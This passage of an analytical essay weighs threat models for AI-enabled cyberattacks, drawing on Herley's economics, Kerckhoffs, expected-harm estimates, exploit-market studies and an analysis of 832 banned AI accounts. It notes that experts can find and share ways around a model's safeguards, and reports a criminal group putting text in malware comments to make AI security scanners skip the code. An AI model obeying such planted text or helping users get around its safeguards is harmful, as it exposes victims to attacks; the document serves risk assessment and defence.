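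The best reply to the argument from displacement is that defenders have limited budgets. Böhme and Moore conclude from their own model that a defender who is very unsure where attacks will come from may do better to wait and then block the routes that attackers use. Suppose there are ten plausible routes, only two of which are profitable, and each costs $50 to block. Blocking all ten costs $500. A defender who waits suffers one attack on each of the two profitable routes and then blocks both. If each attack costs the victim $100, waiting costs $300 in total and is the better choice. If each attack costs $1,000, waiting costs $2,100, so it is better to block all ten routes at the start.

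Waiting is therefore reasonable when a defender can notice the first attack, survive it and respond before many more follow, but less so if a few rare attacks could do most of the harm.

The argument also affects how to read evidence about AI. If criminals make little use of an AI model for phishing, the model may be bad at it, or a rented kit may already do the job for less. If police shut down the kits, criminals might turn to the AI model in the second case but not in the first. An assessor who looks only at current misuse cannot tell which explanation is right.

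### One person can find a method that thousands use

Even if most attackers are too unskilled to find a way around a good defence, they may be able to use a method that someone else found.

Suppose it costs $50,000 to find a method and 5,000 people then use it. Each person's share of the cost is $10. If the defender shuts the method off after 100 uses, each share rises to $500. Under Herley's profit condition, if each use also takes $20 worth of someone's time and brings in $200, the method has to last about 278 uses to pay for itself (50,000 ÷ 180).

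Testing an AI model's safeguards only with novices who work alone could badly underestimate the risk from novices. If an expert can find a reliable way around the safeguards and write it down, novices can follow the instructions. Kerckhoffs used the same reasoning in his reply to the officers who wanted a cipher that would last four hours. They were thinking of the effort needed to read one message, but an enemy who had found the key could read every other message that used it without repeating that effort.

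The calculation also shows why defenders should care how long a method keeps working. Kerckhoffs's third requirement was that users should be able to change the key whenever they wished. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, remark that people often forget this requirement, although it matters a good deal when an enemy already knows the rest of the system. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can similarly change its safeguards after someone finds a way around them, but it cannot update other people's copies of a model it has published for download.

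Sharing can lower the cost only so far, because a widely used method runs into the same visibility and competition as Herley's mass attacks. A finder who wants to make money may therefore sell to only a few customers at a high price. But researchers and hobbyists often publish what they find for free. Users then pay nothing for the method, and only a fast response from the defender can make it unprofitable.

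Even a freely available method may cover only one stage of an attack, and Herley's constraints still apply to the other stages. The argument is therefore a good reason to assume that skilled people will search for a method, but not that everyone who later uses it will be equally skilled at the rest of the attack.

### The best attackers are the least likely to be seen

In the 1590s, members of the Catholic League, who opposed Henri IV of France, wrote to the Spanish government in cipher. Henri had some of their letters intercepted and gave them to the mathematician François Viète, who worked out the key. According to Kerckhoffs, the king was then able to follow his enemies' plots for nearly two years. If the League had judged its cipher during that time by the number of break-ins it knew of, it would have thought the cipher was secure.

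Computer intrusions can be just as hard to notice. The Pfleegers note that a silent interceptor may leave no trace, whereas people soon notice a disabled system. They add that some organisations neither investigate nor prosecute computer crimes, for fear of bad publicity. With the RAND researchers' evidence of state intrusions that stayed hidden for years, this makes it very likely that public records understate skilled attacks.

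How much the records understate skilled attacks depends on how often defenders notice each kind of attack. If defenders noticed 90% of 10,000 crude attacks and 5% of 100 skilled ones, the records would contain 9,000 crude attacks and 5 skilled ones. Skilled attacks would then make up about 0.06% of recorded attacks, but about 1% of all attacks. A researcher who knew both detection rates could correct for this, but nobody knows the rate for skilled attacks.

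This leaves room for a great deal of speculation, and Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains why it is hard to keep in check. One example is the claim that a password must have more than six characters to be secure. To refute it, someone would have to show that no attacker will ever guess a particular password of six or fewer characters, which is impossible because an attacker may always guess it tomorrow. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, and even that does not refute the claim.

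By contrast, a claim that a defence is sufficient is easy to test, because one successful attack disproves it. Herley concludes that mistakes get corrected in only one direction. A new attack, or even speculation about one, can persuade people to add a defence, but no observation can prove that a defence was never necessary.

Even the claim that a measure improves security is hard to test. Passengers fare the same with or without lifeboats until a ship sinks, so finding no difference between them does not prove that lifeboats are useless. If an attack affects one user in a million each year, researchers might have to follow millions of people for several years to find out whether a defence against it works. Herley particularly dislikes the phrase "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", because nobody can show convincingly that this condition has been met. When no attack comes, people can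 always decide that the attackers were not motivated enough.

As a partial remedy, Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. An AI developer might predict that ten experienced professionals with $1 million and several months could not get past its model's safeguards. A team with those resources could prove the prediction wrong. The test would show only what such a team can do, so the developer would still need other evidence about whether any such team exists and would want to attack.

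Herley's argument has a gap when the attacker is hidden, because it relies on people recognising a bad outcome when it happens. That is a reasonable assumption for an emptied bank account but not for secretly copied documents. The League's cipher had failed, but its users did not get the news that would have shown them this. When attacks go unnoticed, the belief that a defence is sufficient can also survive for years after it has become false.

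Herley therefore gives a good reason not to accept "a capable attacker might come" as a justification for every defence. But the argument concerns standards of evidence and does not show that capable attackers are rare.

### A weak test says little about a strong attacker

Kerckhoffs was astonished that scholars and teachers recommended ciphers for use in war that a moderately experienced codebreaker could certainly solve in less than an hour. He thought people overestimated their ciphers partly because hardly anyone had published serious work on codebreaking. During the Russo-Turkish war, the French war ministry received a coded message from one of its military attachés on a Sunday, when the official with the key was away. The minister asked his son, a staff officer, to try it without the key, and his son solved it within a few hours.

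A tester's failure to find a flaw is informative only if the tester would probably have found one that existed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system has a 50% chance of having a serious flaw, and that a weak tester would find the flaw 5% of the time and a strong tester 80% of the time. If the weak tester finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls only to about 49%, compared with about 17% if the strong tester finds nothing.

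Another of Dolev and Yao's examples shows that a weak test can hide the harm done by an attempted improvement. They took the repaired protocol, which puts the users' names inside the encrypted text, and added another layer of encryption around the secret. This made the protocol breakable again. The saboteur can start two new conversations with Alice and present parts of her earlier correspondence as new secrets. Alice follows the rules and removes the encryption for the saboteur one layer at a time. A tester who only listened to the network would find all three versions of the protocol equally secure, although only the repaired one resists the saboteur.

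*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories should and Imre Lakatos thought mathematical theorems did. This fits Herley's point that a successful attack can refute a claim that defenses are sufficient. Anyone who wants to learn from counterexamples has good reason to employ testers capable of finding them.

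However, a test can be too strong to be useful. As Herley wrote in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, defenders who make a limited effort are unlikely to defeat attackers who face no constraints. If testers have unlimited time, money and access, every system may fail, and the results will not help anyone choose between them. A failure also does not show that real attackers would find the same flaw worth exploiting. To make the results useful, assessors have to say how much time, money and access the testers had, and separately consider who has those resources and a reason to use them.

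### The cost of preparing for attacks that never come

The strongest practical objection to assuming a capable adversary is that it leads to unnecessary defences, which use up money and attention. Herley argues that this waste accumulates because people keep adding defences but have no evidence that would lead them to remove any.

Password advice is his main example. Using a different password for each account is enough to stop a theft at one site from affecting the others. But someone with 100 accounts and a random 40-bit password for each would have to remember 4,000 bits, plus about 525 more to match the passwords to the accounts. That is equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 decimal places of π. Hardly anyone could follow the advice for all 100 accounts, even though each password may look like a sensible precaution on its own.

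People then have to choose which advice to ignore. In a survey that Herley cites, 231 computer security experts disagreed widely about the importance of different recommendations for ordinary users. Herley's other references suggest that most users given long lists of such advice stop paying attention.

Some precautions waste more effort than others if they turn out to be unnecessary. Herley distinguishes between defences that take most of their effort at the start and those that require continuing effort. Proving that a protocol is secure against Dolev and Yao's saboteur takes effort once, after which millions of people can use the protocol with little extra trouble, but a password rule takes up every user's time for as long as it remains in force.

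The same distinction applies to AI models. Hiring a skilled team to look for ways around a model's safeguards is mostly a one-off expense for each version. But refusing every request that might help a capable attacker continually hinders people who defend computer systems, because they often need to ask the same questions.

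## The case for modelling several attackers and weighing expected harm

A threat model that covers only amateurs, or only a capable adversary, leaves out the harm the other might do. The third position is to model both and weigh the expected harm from each, since a few determined attackers may do more damage than thousands of amateurs.

### Calculating expected harm

Murray and colleagues estimate the harm from one type of attacker by multiplying four numbers:

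expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

An assessor who wants a total does this for each type of attacker and adds up the results. The figures below are invented.

| | Amateurs | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10,000 | 5 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 100 | 2 |
| Chance of success | 0.1% | 10% |
| Damage per success | $5,000 | $10 million |
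| Expected successes per year | 1,000 | 1 |
| Expected yearly harm | $5 million | $10 million |

The experts make 10 attempts a year and the amateurs make a million, yet the experts cause two-thirds of the expected harm. But if there are actually 30,000 amateurs, they cause $15 million in expected harm, more than the experts do. An analyst could easily miscount the amateurs by a factor of three, because there is no register of criminals.

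The formula uses the victim's loss rather than the attacker's gain, so it also covers spies and vandals, to whom Herley's profit condition does not apply.

An AI developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm the model would add. If the model made the amateurs' attempts 50% more likely to succeed and the experts' attempts 10% more likely, it would add $2.5 million of harm through the amateurs and $1 million through the experts. The amateurs would matter more to the decision, even though the experts do more harm overall. Small increases also compound because the four numbers are multiplied together, so a model that raised each of them by 20% would roughly double the harm (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

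### What capability scores leave out

AI developers have mostly assessed the risk of misuse by testing what a model can do and adding safeguards once its capabilities reach a certain level. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that such tests of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, measure only part of the risk. Risk assessors in other fields identify a hazard, estimate how often it will occur and work out how bad the consequences would be. A capability test identifies a hazard, but it does not show how many attackers will use the model or how much harm they will do.

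In their paper, Lukošiūtė and Swanda of the technology company Cisco expect attackers to adopt an AI tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many victims at once, requires little expertise or helps them get past defences. The resulting harm depends on who adopts the tool, and on whether it makes a new kind of attack possible or enables people to attack who could not have done so before.

AI-written phishing emails seem to meet all the conditions for adoption, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda saw little sign that attackers were using them widely, and reports of phishing had not jumped after chatbots appeared. Perhaps writing the emails was never what limited attackers. Researchers may also have tested the wrong skill. If Herley is right about scam emails, some scammers want a message that puts off everyone except the most gullible, and testing how convincingly AI writes does not measure whether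 it can produce one.

Security researchers have misjudged attackers' interests before. Since 2013 they have written thousands of papers on adversarial examples, images with tiny, calculated changes that make an AI system misidentify them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of an attacker using adversarial examples to cause harm in a working system. People who wanted to fool a camera used simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

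These cases are good evidence that attackers do not automatically use a capability once it exists, but weaker evidence about what attackers will do later. Lukošiūtė and Swanda allow that adoption of AI phishing might be gradual. In their own case study, they used 100 prompts based on common attack methods and found that the models of early 2025 usually agreed to help but were only moderately accurate. They judged the risk from this use to be moderate. Those scores are now out of date, so an assessor would have to repeat the test with newer models.

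Adoption is easy to add to the formula. If AI tripled the harm done by each attacker who used it, but only 20% of attackers did, total harm would rise by 40%, compared with 200% if all of them did.

### Looking for the stages that cost attackers most

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* argues that the main danger is a sharp fall in the cost of attack stages that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on rare skills. It proposes tracking the cost of a basket of attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

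To fill the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, together with records of past breaches. The 12,000 were not all successful attacks, and some were as simple as asking about a published software flaw. The researchers settled on seven types of attack:

- phishing
- malicious software
- denial of service
- interception of communications
- the use of flaws that a software maker does not yet know about
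- two common kinds of attack on websites, called SQL injection and cross-site scripting

They chose types that were common or severe and in which AI seemed likely to help.

Next they looked for bottlenecks, which they define as stages that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources. Ten security experts at Google estimated what it would cost to repeat thirteen very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. The experts had to imagine a colleague of average skill doing the work without AI.

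Preparing the tools for the attack was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen cases and took about 36% of the resources on average. Researching the target was a bottleneck in seven and took about 19%. With so few cases, a single case can badly distort an average. For example, the final stage, in which the attackers carry out their goal, cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without the SolarWinds espionage operation of 2020.

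Testers can then measure how much an AI model eases each bottleneck. The researchers first tried this with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges. Google has since released far more capable models, so that score is also out of date. Their more lasting finding was that existing tests concentrated on exploiting software flaws and neglected other stages of an attack where AI might help, such as researching targets and avoiding detection.

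The basket includes both crude and sophisticated attacks, but the researchers do not weigh one kind of attacker against another. Working out the harm from a fall in costs also requires estimating how many more people would attack, how often and with what results.

### Nine attackers, from amateurs to spies

Murray and colleagues made estimates of this kind in a December 2025 study led and published by the non-profit SaferAI. They combined different attackers, victims and methods into nine scenarios. They preferred combinations that had been common, and left out any that seemed unrealistic or in which they expected AI to make little difference.

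| Attacker | Attack | Victim | Expected harm with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing, then invoice fraud | Smaller companies and regional banks | Higher (the largest rise) |
| OC2 | Data theft with bought passwords, then extortion | Organisations with sensitive data, such as law firms | Higher |
| OC2 | Phishing to obtain passwords and sell them to other criminals | Smaller companies | Higher |
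| OC3 | Denial of service, sometimes with a ransom demand | Banks, retailers and telecoms companies | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Companies with revenue of $10–50 million | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Companies with revenue of $250 million–$1 billion | Lower |
| OC4 | Sabotage | An electricity company with about 500,000 customers | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage | An electricity company with 7–9 million customers | Higher |
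| OC5 | Espionage | A large aerospace and weapons company | Lower |

For each scenario, they first estimated the harm without AI. For ransomware attacks on smaller companies, they started with roughly 700 affiliates of ransomware services and narrowed these to groups of about ten people who attacked companies of this size, both stole and encrypted data, and got in through software flaws. They estimated that about 10 groups fit this description. They also estimated that each group made 200 attempts a year, after three different calculations gave 150, 350 and 400.

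To get the chance of success, Murray and colleagues multiply the chances of completing each of nine stages:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064

These are, in order, the chances of getting into the network, running malicious code, gaining administrator rights, finding the important systems, spreading to them, collecting data, staying in control, copying the data out and disabling the victim's systems. Each success costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and $165,000 in ransom, where the second figure is an average that includes the 70% of victims who pay nothing. With the total rounded to $0.8 million, the expected yearly harm is

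10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

Murray and colleagues compared the ransom part of this estimate with outside figures. If every affiliate earned as much per person as these groups, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, reported $813 million for 2024. The two figures are reasonably close, but the comparison does not test the estimate of recovery costs, which make up about 80% of the harm.

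#### Human and simulated experts

Murray and colleagues then invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change the numbers in this scenario, and nine took part. The experts looked at tasks from two benchmarks, or standard tests of AI: Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that people had reported for rewards. For each task, they estimated what would happen if attackers had an AI that could do it. They gave a best guess and a range, discussed their reasons at a workshop and then estimated again.

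Experts at the workshop also disagreed about what constrains attackers. Some thought AI would bring in few new ransomware groups, because the hardest part was being accepted as an affiliate. LockBit, for example, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought new groups could use old, publicly available ransomware without becoming affiliates. The first group replied that victims pay only criminals with a reputation.

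This one scenario required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used simulated experts. They had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produce estimates from the point of view of each of five invented professionals, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

#### What they found

Expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, though Murray and colleagues had deliberately chosen scenarios in which they expected AI to help. The rise was largest for amateur phishing, where the simulated experts thought AI would make it easier to research victims and personalise emails.

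AI did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. This does not show that it helps them equally. The scenarios differ in their victims and methods as well as their attackers, so the results cannot isolate the effect of an attacker's skill.

None of the four numbers in the formula explained most of the increase across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause, partly because the simulated experts thought more attempts would raise the risk of getting caught. Murray and colleagues also looked for signs that AI would let attackers move on to bigger victims. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware, where AI drew more groups to smaller companies but hardly any to large ones. They found some sign of it for electricity companies, especially with more advanced AI.

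The two falls in expected harm look as though AI had made large companies and military secrets safer. Part of the explanation is that the simulated experts expected the AI of the time to mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other part comes from the way they expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues work out the average from a lower limit a, a best guess m and an upper limit b:

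average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the best guess without AI is 10 groups, with limits of 1 and 100, which gives an average of 23.5. If a simulated expert's best guess with AI is 11 groups, with limits of 5 and 17, the average is only 11. The best guess has gone up, but the average has more than halved because the upper limit is so much lower. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges like this. The same thing happened to individual numbers in several other scenarios, so some of the estimated rises are probably too small.

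A comparison with human experts gives another reason to suspect that the simulated experts' figures are too low. In the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger rise in total harm, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. But the human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently after overlooking the starting value. No record of real attacks exists to show which group was more accurate.

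#### How far the results can be used

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, though they think the results may help with comparing risks and judging their direction. Their estimates for "current" AI are also dated, because they rely on the best scores the team could find in October 2025, which were 55% on Cybench for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.5% on BountyBench for an OpenAI system. They also estimated considerably more harm from an AI that could reliably do all the tasks in both benchmarks. After another year of progress, those estimates are probably more relevant.

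The study assumes that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI and that no safeguard hinders them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's objection about adoption therefore applies to it, even though Swanda is an author of both papers. The benchmarks are also poorly suited to estimating some of the numbers. For example, the experts had no test of negotiation, so they had to use hacking puzzles, some of them about cryptography, to judge the effect on ransom payments.

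Adding up the nine results would not give the total risk from cyberattacks. Some results overlap, since the harm from criminals who sell passwords includes the ransomware attacks their customers carry out. The formula also treats types of attacker as separate, although an expert who publishes a new method may improve every amateur's chance of success. Attacks that nobody has tried yet are also very hard to include. If no amateur currently attacks uranium-processing plants, the starting figure is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero.

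### Whether guesses give false precision

A figure like $102 million is less precise than it sounds. For the same ransomware scenario with the AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' estimates imply a 90% chance that the yearly harm lies between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion. The upper figure is about 200 times the lower one, and in the invented example a factor of three was enough to reverse the order of the amateurs and experts. The true uncertainty may be greater still, because the simulated experts were more confident than the human ones.

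Multiplying many guesses together can also turn small errors into a large one. If the estimate for each of the nine stages of a ransomware attack were 10% below the true value, the estimated chance of success would be 39% of the true chance (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39).

Still, some guesses matter much more than others, and writing them all down shows which. Murray and colleagues think there could be anywhere from 1 to 40 groups in the ransomware scenario, and that range alone can change the estimate of expected harm 40-fold. Their ransom figure looks just as doubtful. They took a survey average of $106,000, treated it as a median and multiplied it by about five to get a mean of $550,000. But if $106,000 was already the mean, expected harm would fall by only about 16%, because most of the cost is in recovery. A better count of the groups would therefore improve the estimate more than a better ransom figure.

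The ratio of harm with AI to harm without it is more reliable than either total. If an assessor counts twice as many attacker groups as exist in both cases, the error cancels out when they divide one total by the other. They might therefore be right that AI increases ransomware harm by half without knowing how much harm ransomware does. But the error does affect a comparison of how much harm AI adds through ransomware and through espionage, because that comparison depends on the totals.

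In a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) defend the use of numbers because people can check them. If someone predicts that AI will multiply damage by ten and no such rise follows, others can look for the mistake. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. This partly answers Herley's complaint about security claims that no evidence could disprove.

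Predictions of expected harm are easiest to check when they concern large changes in common attacks. Chainalysis found that ransomware payments fell by about 36% in 2024, and with swings that large, a 20% rise caused by AI could easily go unnoticed. Predictions about rare attacks are harder to check. Suppose a major attack on a power grid has a 2% chance of happening each year, and AI doubles this to 4%. The chance of ten years without an attack would fall only from about 82% to about 66%, so a decade without one would be very weak evidence about whether the prediction was right.

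The companion paper also points out that numerical estimates can be compared with a fixed limit. US aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flying hours. A similar limit for AI would be hard to enforce at present. A regulator that set the limit at $500 million a year for this kind of ransomware could not tell from the estimates whether AI had exceeded it.

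Wisakanto and colleagues, whose work the companion paper discusses, use broad bands instead of precise probabilities. Bands make the uncertainty easier to see but do not reduce it. If each band covered a tenfold range of harm, such as $1 million to $10 million, the ransomware estimate would span four bands.

Assuming a single attacker also involves guesswork. A developer who considers only amateurs or only experts is treating the expected harm from the other group as zero. Either guess is harder to defend than most of the numbers in the ransomware estimate.

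A developer can sometimes make a decision even when the range of estimates is very wide. Suppose a safeguard would prevent 20% of the harm in the ransomware scenario. That would save $1.8 million a year at the low end of the range and $350 million at the high end. If the safeguard cost $1 million a year, it would be worth having at either end. If it cost $100 million, the answer would depend on where in the range the true figure lay, so the developer would need better estimates.

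## What attackers are seen to do, with and without AI

Evidence from real attacks can replace some of the guesses in an estimate of expected harm. It can also test a central claim in the case for modelling constrained attackers, that attackers take the cheapest route that works. Much of the evidence from before attackers had useful AI is about exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws.

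### Why mass attackers keep using old exploits

Mass attackers are slow to change methods, and *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) offers an economic explanation. Writing a new exploit takes a lot of skilled labour, while keeping an old one in use takes little, because attackers can automatically disguise it from antivirus software. A new exploit also earns extra money only from machines that the old one cannot reach. Security standards, by contrast, often call for organisations to fix every severe flaw in their software, on the assumption that attackers will eventually exploit any flaw they can.

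In their model, an attacker's exploits work at first on a share θ of N machines. Owners install fixes at a rate λ, so the number of machines still open to attack after time t is

Nθe^(−λt)

A new exploit would raise the share from θ to θ′. If each machine brings in r a year and the attacker discounts future income at a yearly rate δ, the model's equations imply that the new exploit can pay for itself only if

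rN(θ′ − θ) / (λ + δ) > C

where C is the cost of writing it. Suppose there are a million machines, each brings in $1 a year, and λ + δ is 1. The old exploit works on 30% of the machines. A second exploit for the same version of the same program might raise this to 31%, which would be worth $10,000. An exploit for a different version might raise it to 40%, which would be worth $100,000. If either would cost $50,000 to write, only the one for the different version is worthwhile.

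Allodi and colleagues used the model to predict that mass attackers would mostly use one exploit for each version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new exploits.

To test these, they used records from the antivirus company Symantec covering more than a million computers for up to three years each. They built about 2.3 million pairs, each matching an earlier attack with a later one on similar computers, and checked whether both attacks used the same flaw.

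In all four software categories studied, the later attack was most likely to use the same flaw as the earlier one. Even among pairs of attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit. For browser plug-ins, attacks on a second flaw in the same version were the rarest kind, as the model predicts. For servers, the results were too close to tell whether the prediction held.

Attackers often used two flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer. This apparent contradiction of the model came from a single pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7. The published exploit for one was essentially the exploit for the other with the variables renamed, so attackers used both because the second had taken almost no work to write.

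This exception matters for AI because attackers in the model no longer have a reason to wait as the cost of a new exploit falls towards zero. Allodi and colleagues note that the all-powerful attacker of traditional threat models is then a special case of their model. If AI makes exploits very cheap to write, the slowness of past attackers will be a poor guide to the future.

The statistical fit is also weaker than the overall pattern suggests. The difficulty of exploiting a flaw, the control it gave the attacker and the time between attacks together explained less than 2% of the variation in the number of machines attacked (on a logarithmic scale). Adding details such as users' countries raised this to 13%. The theory describes mass attackers reasonably well in general, but it would poorly predict how many machines an attack on a particular flaw will reach.

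Attackers may also have been slow because only a few people could write good exploits and they had no time to write more. Allodi and colleagues think this unlikely, since several sellers were competing in underground markets, but they could not observe the exploit writers directly. Their data came from antivirus software, which detects only the attacks it recognises, so the counts overrepresent familiar methods. The study also excludes highly skilled groups that attack chosen victims. Allodi and colleagues mention that some profit-seeking criminals, those who attack chip-and-PIN cards, rapidly update a small set of methods.

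### What criminals pay for exploits

In *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018), Luca Allodi also studied how attackers get exploits. He used a false identity to join a Russian criminal market he calls RuMarket. The market expelled inactive members in 2013 after Russian authorities arrested a prominent member, and Allodi spent more than six months building a reputation on related forums to get back in.

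Sellers offered exploits in 38 packages. Exploit kits, which handle every step from finding vulnerable visitors to installing malware, cost an average of $694 to rent for three weeks, while exploits sold on their own cost an average of $2,973. The kits were cheaper partly because their exploits were older. Half of the exploits in kits reached the market more than nine months after the flaw became public, while half of those sold alone did so within about two and a half months. No exploit went on sale before the US government's public database had listed the flaw.

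Advertisements for kits drew about ten times as many replies as those for other packages, so buyers mostly wanted the cheap, old and convenient product. Allodi then compared the market with Symantec's records of large-scale attacks. As a rule of thumb, when the price of an exploit doubled, the odds that attackers used it at scale halved. If an exploit costing $1,000 had even odds of being used at scale, a similar one costing $4,000 would have odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance.

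This is good evidence that price and use are related, though it comes from one market with only six kits. It also covers only customers choosing from what is on sale, so it would leave out anyone who finds a new flaw and keeps it secret.

### How many known flaws attackers exploit

Most software flaws never attract a known attack, but estimates of the share that do vary widely. Allodi and colleagues cite research that found web attacks concentrated on about 100 of 50,000 known flaws, or 0.2%. Allodi also cites an estimate of about 15%. The French technology site Clubic reported in November that the security company VulnCheck put the figure for 2026 near 1.4%. The estimates probably differ so much because the researchers counted different software and accepted different evidence of an attack.

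The number of exploited flaws can also grow without attackers becoming less selective. According to Clubic, people had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. If attackers exploited 1.4% of flaws, defenders would face 700 exploited flaws out of 50,000, but 1,400 out of 100,000.

Some attackers exploit a flaw before it becomes public. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* counts 884 flaws for which VulnCheck first saw evidence of attacks in 2025. Attacks on about 256 of them (28.96%) had begun on or before the day the flaw was published. Many of these would have been zero-days, flaws that the software's maker did not know about when the attacks began.

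Ransomware groups seem to use many flaws that came to light because someone was already exploiting them. BriefGlance's *VulnCheck Report* puts the share at 56.4% of ransomware-related flaws in 2025. BriefGlance infers that criminals are increasingly buying or developing their own zero-day exploits. They may be, but the figure does not show who exploited each flaw first. A spy might have used a flaw before a ransomware group copied the method.

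Either way, ransomware groups behave differently from RuMarket's customers. Herley's profit condition can explain this, because a group that hopes for a ransom of several million dollars can afford a costly exploit, while someone who earns a dollar from each infected computer cannot. That exploit may be the group's cheapest way into a well-defended company, so attackers who choose the cheapest route may still use expensive tools.

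### Capable attackers often need no exploit

To find evidence about more capable attackers, Volodymyr Styran and Denys Yashchuk examined 46 reports by CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency team, on Russian cyber operations against Ukrainian targets. Their conference paper is *Rethinking Exploitation in Cyber War*, and Styran (2026) explains its findings in *Exploits Were Never the Point*. Uren and The Grugq (2026) describe the pair as members of Ukraine's cyber security agency in *Between Two Nerds*.

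In 35% of the operations, the attackers succeeded without a software exploit. They got in with stolen passwords, badly configured services or the unwitting help of an employee or supplier. Exploits were most useful for getting in, but 58% of cases involved none even at that stage. Once inside, the attackers mostly used stolen passwords and the victim's own administrative tools. Styran and Yashchuk found no exploits used to keep access, control the infected machines or copy data out.

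They also surveyed 25 professionals who break into networks to test them. These experts correctly expected exploits to matter most at the start, but overestimated how often attackers used them by between 14 and 55 percentage points. They made this error even though they were estimating something they did for a living, so Murray and colleagues' estimates of AI risk, which also depend on expert judgement, may also be off.

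The CERT-UA evidence could make some operations look simpler than they were, because Styran and Yashchuk counted an exploit only if the report confirmed one, and investigators may have missed some. The reports also cover only one war. But Styran points to similar figures from commercial companies. The security company Mandiant, for example, found exploits in 33% of cases of initial access and 0.2% of cases of movement between machines.

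If the pattern holds more widely, a defender who prepares only for rare exploits will miss much of what capable attackers do. The records do not show what the same attackers would have done if passwords had not worked. Some may have been saving exploits for harder targets, and Styran lists preserving a zero-day as one reason to choose another method.

Styran also believes that generative AI has made deception and password theft grow at least as fast as the use of exploits. This is plausible because repetitive work is the easiest to automate, but the 46 reports cannot confirm it, since it concerns events after the study.

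### Simple attacks on machine-learning systems

Lukošiūtė and Swanda pointed out that attackers often use simple methods against AI systems too. Apruzzese and colleagues made the same argument in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, whose title refers to the calculations behind adversarial examples. In one of the paper's case studies, people trying to get phishing pages past an automated detector used much simpler tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo.

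In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with what researchers assume about six well-studied kinds of attack. Each kind was possible in practice, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information about the system that a real attacker would seldom have. The survey covered how companies use AI, so it shows which attacks are feasible, not which ones people attempt.

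Google's September 2026 report on the misuse of AI describes a more recent case. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, a criminal group called UNC6780 put text in the comments of its malicious code to make AI security scanners fail or skip the code. The group needed some understanding of how AI scanners work, but not the kind of calculation that researchers have studied.

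### What people did with 832 banned accounts

AI companies can see what some attackers ask their models to do. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The analysis covers only the accounts banned in that time for which Anthropic had enough detail to match the user's activity to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue.

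They recorded 13,873 actions, covering all 14 tactics in the catalogue. The table lists some of the most common uses of Claude and, in the last row, one of the rarest.

| What the user sought help with | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding defences, by any method | 84.4% |
| Building attack tools | 69% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
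| Disabling or weakening security tools | 54.9% |
| Moving from one machine to others in a network | 6.5% |

Most users wanted help with preparation, and far fewer used Claude to move through a victim's network. Google's experts also judged preparing tools to be a bottleneck more often than any other stage in the thirteen past attacks whose costs they estimated. These users may have chosen AI for a task that would otherwise have taken a lot of skilled work. Or they may have found it less useful for later stages, or never have reached them.

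The mix of requests changed slightly between the first and second halves of the year. Requests related to building tools fell by 12% and those related to phishing by 8.6%, while attempts to find out which accounts exist on a system rose by 8.9% and automated copying of data out of it rose by 6.2%. An attacker doing either of the last two is usually already inside the system.

#### The risk score

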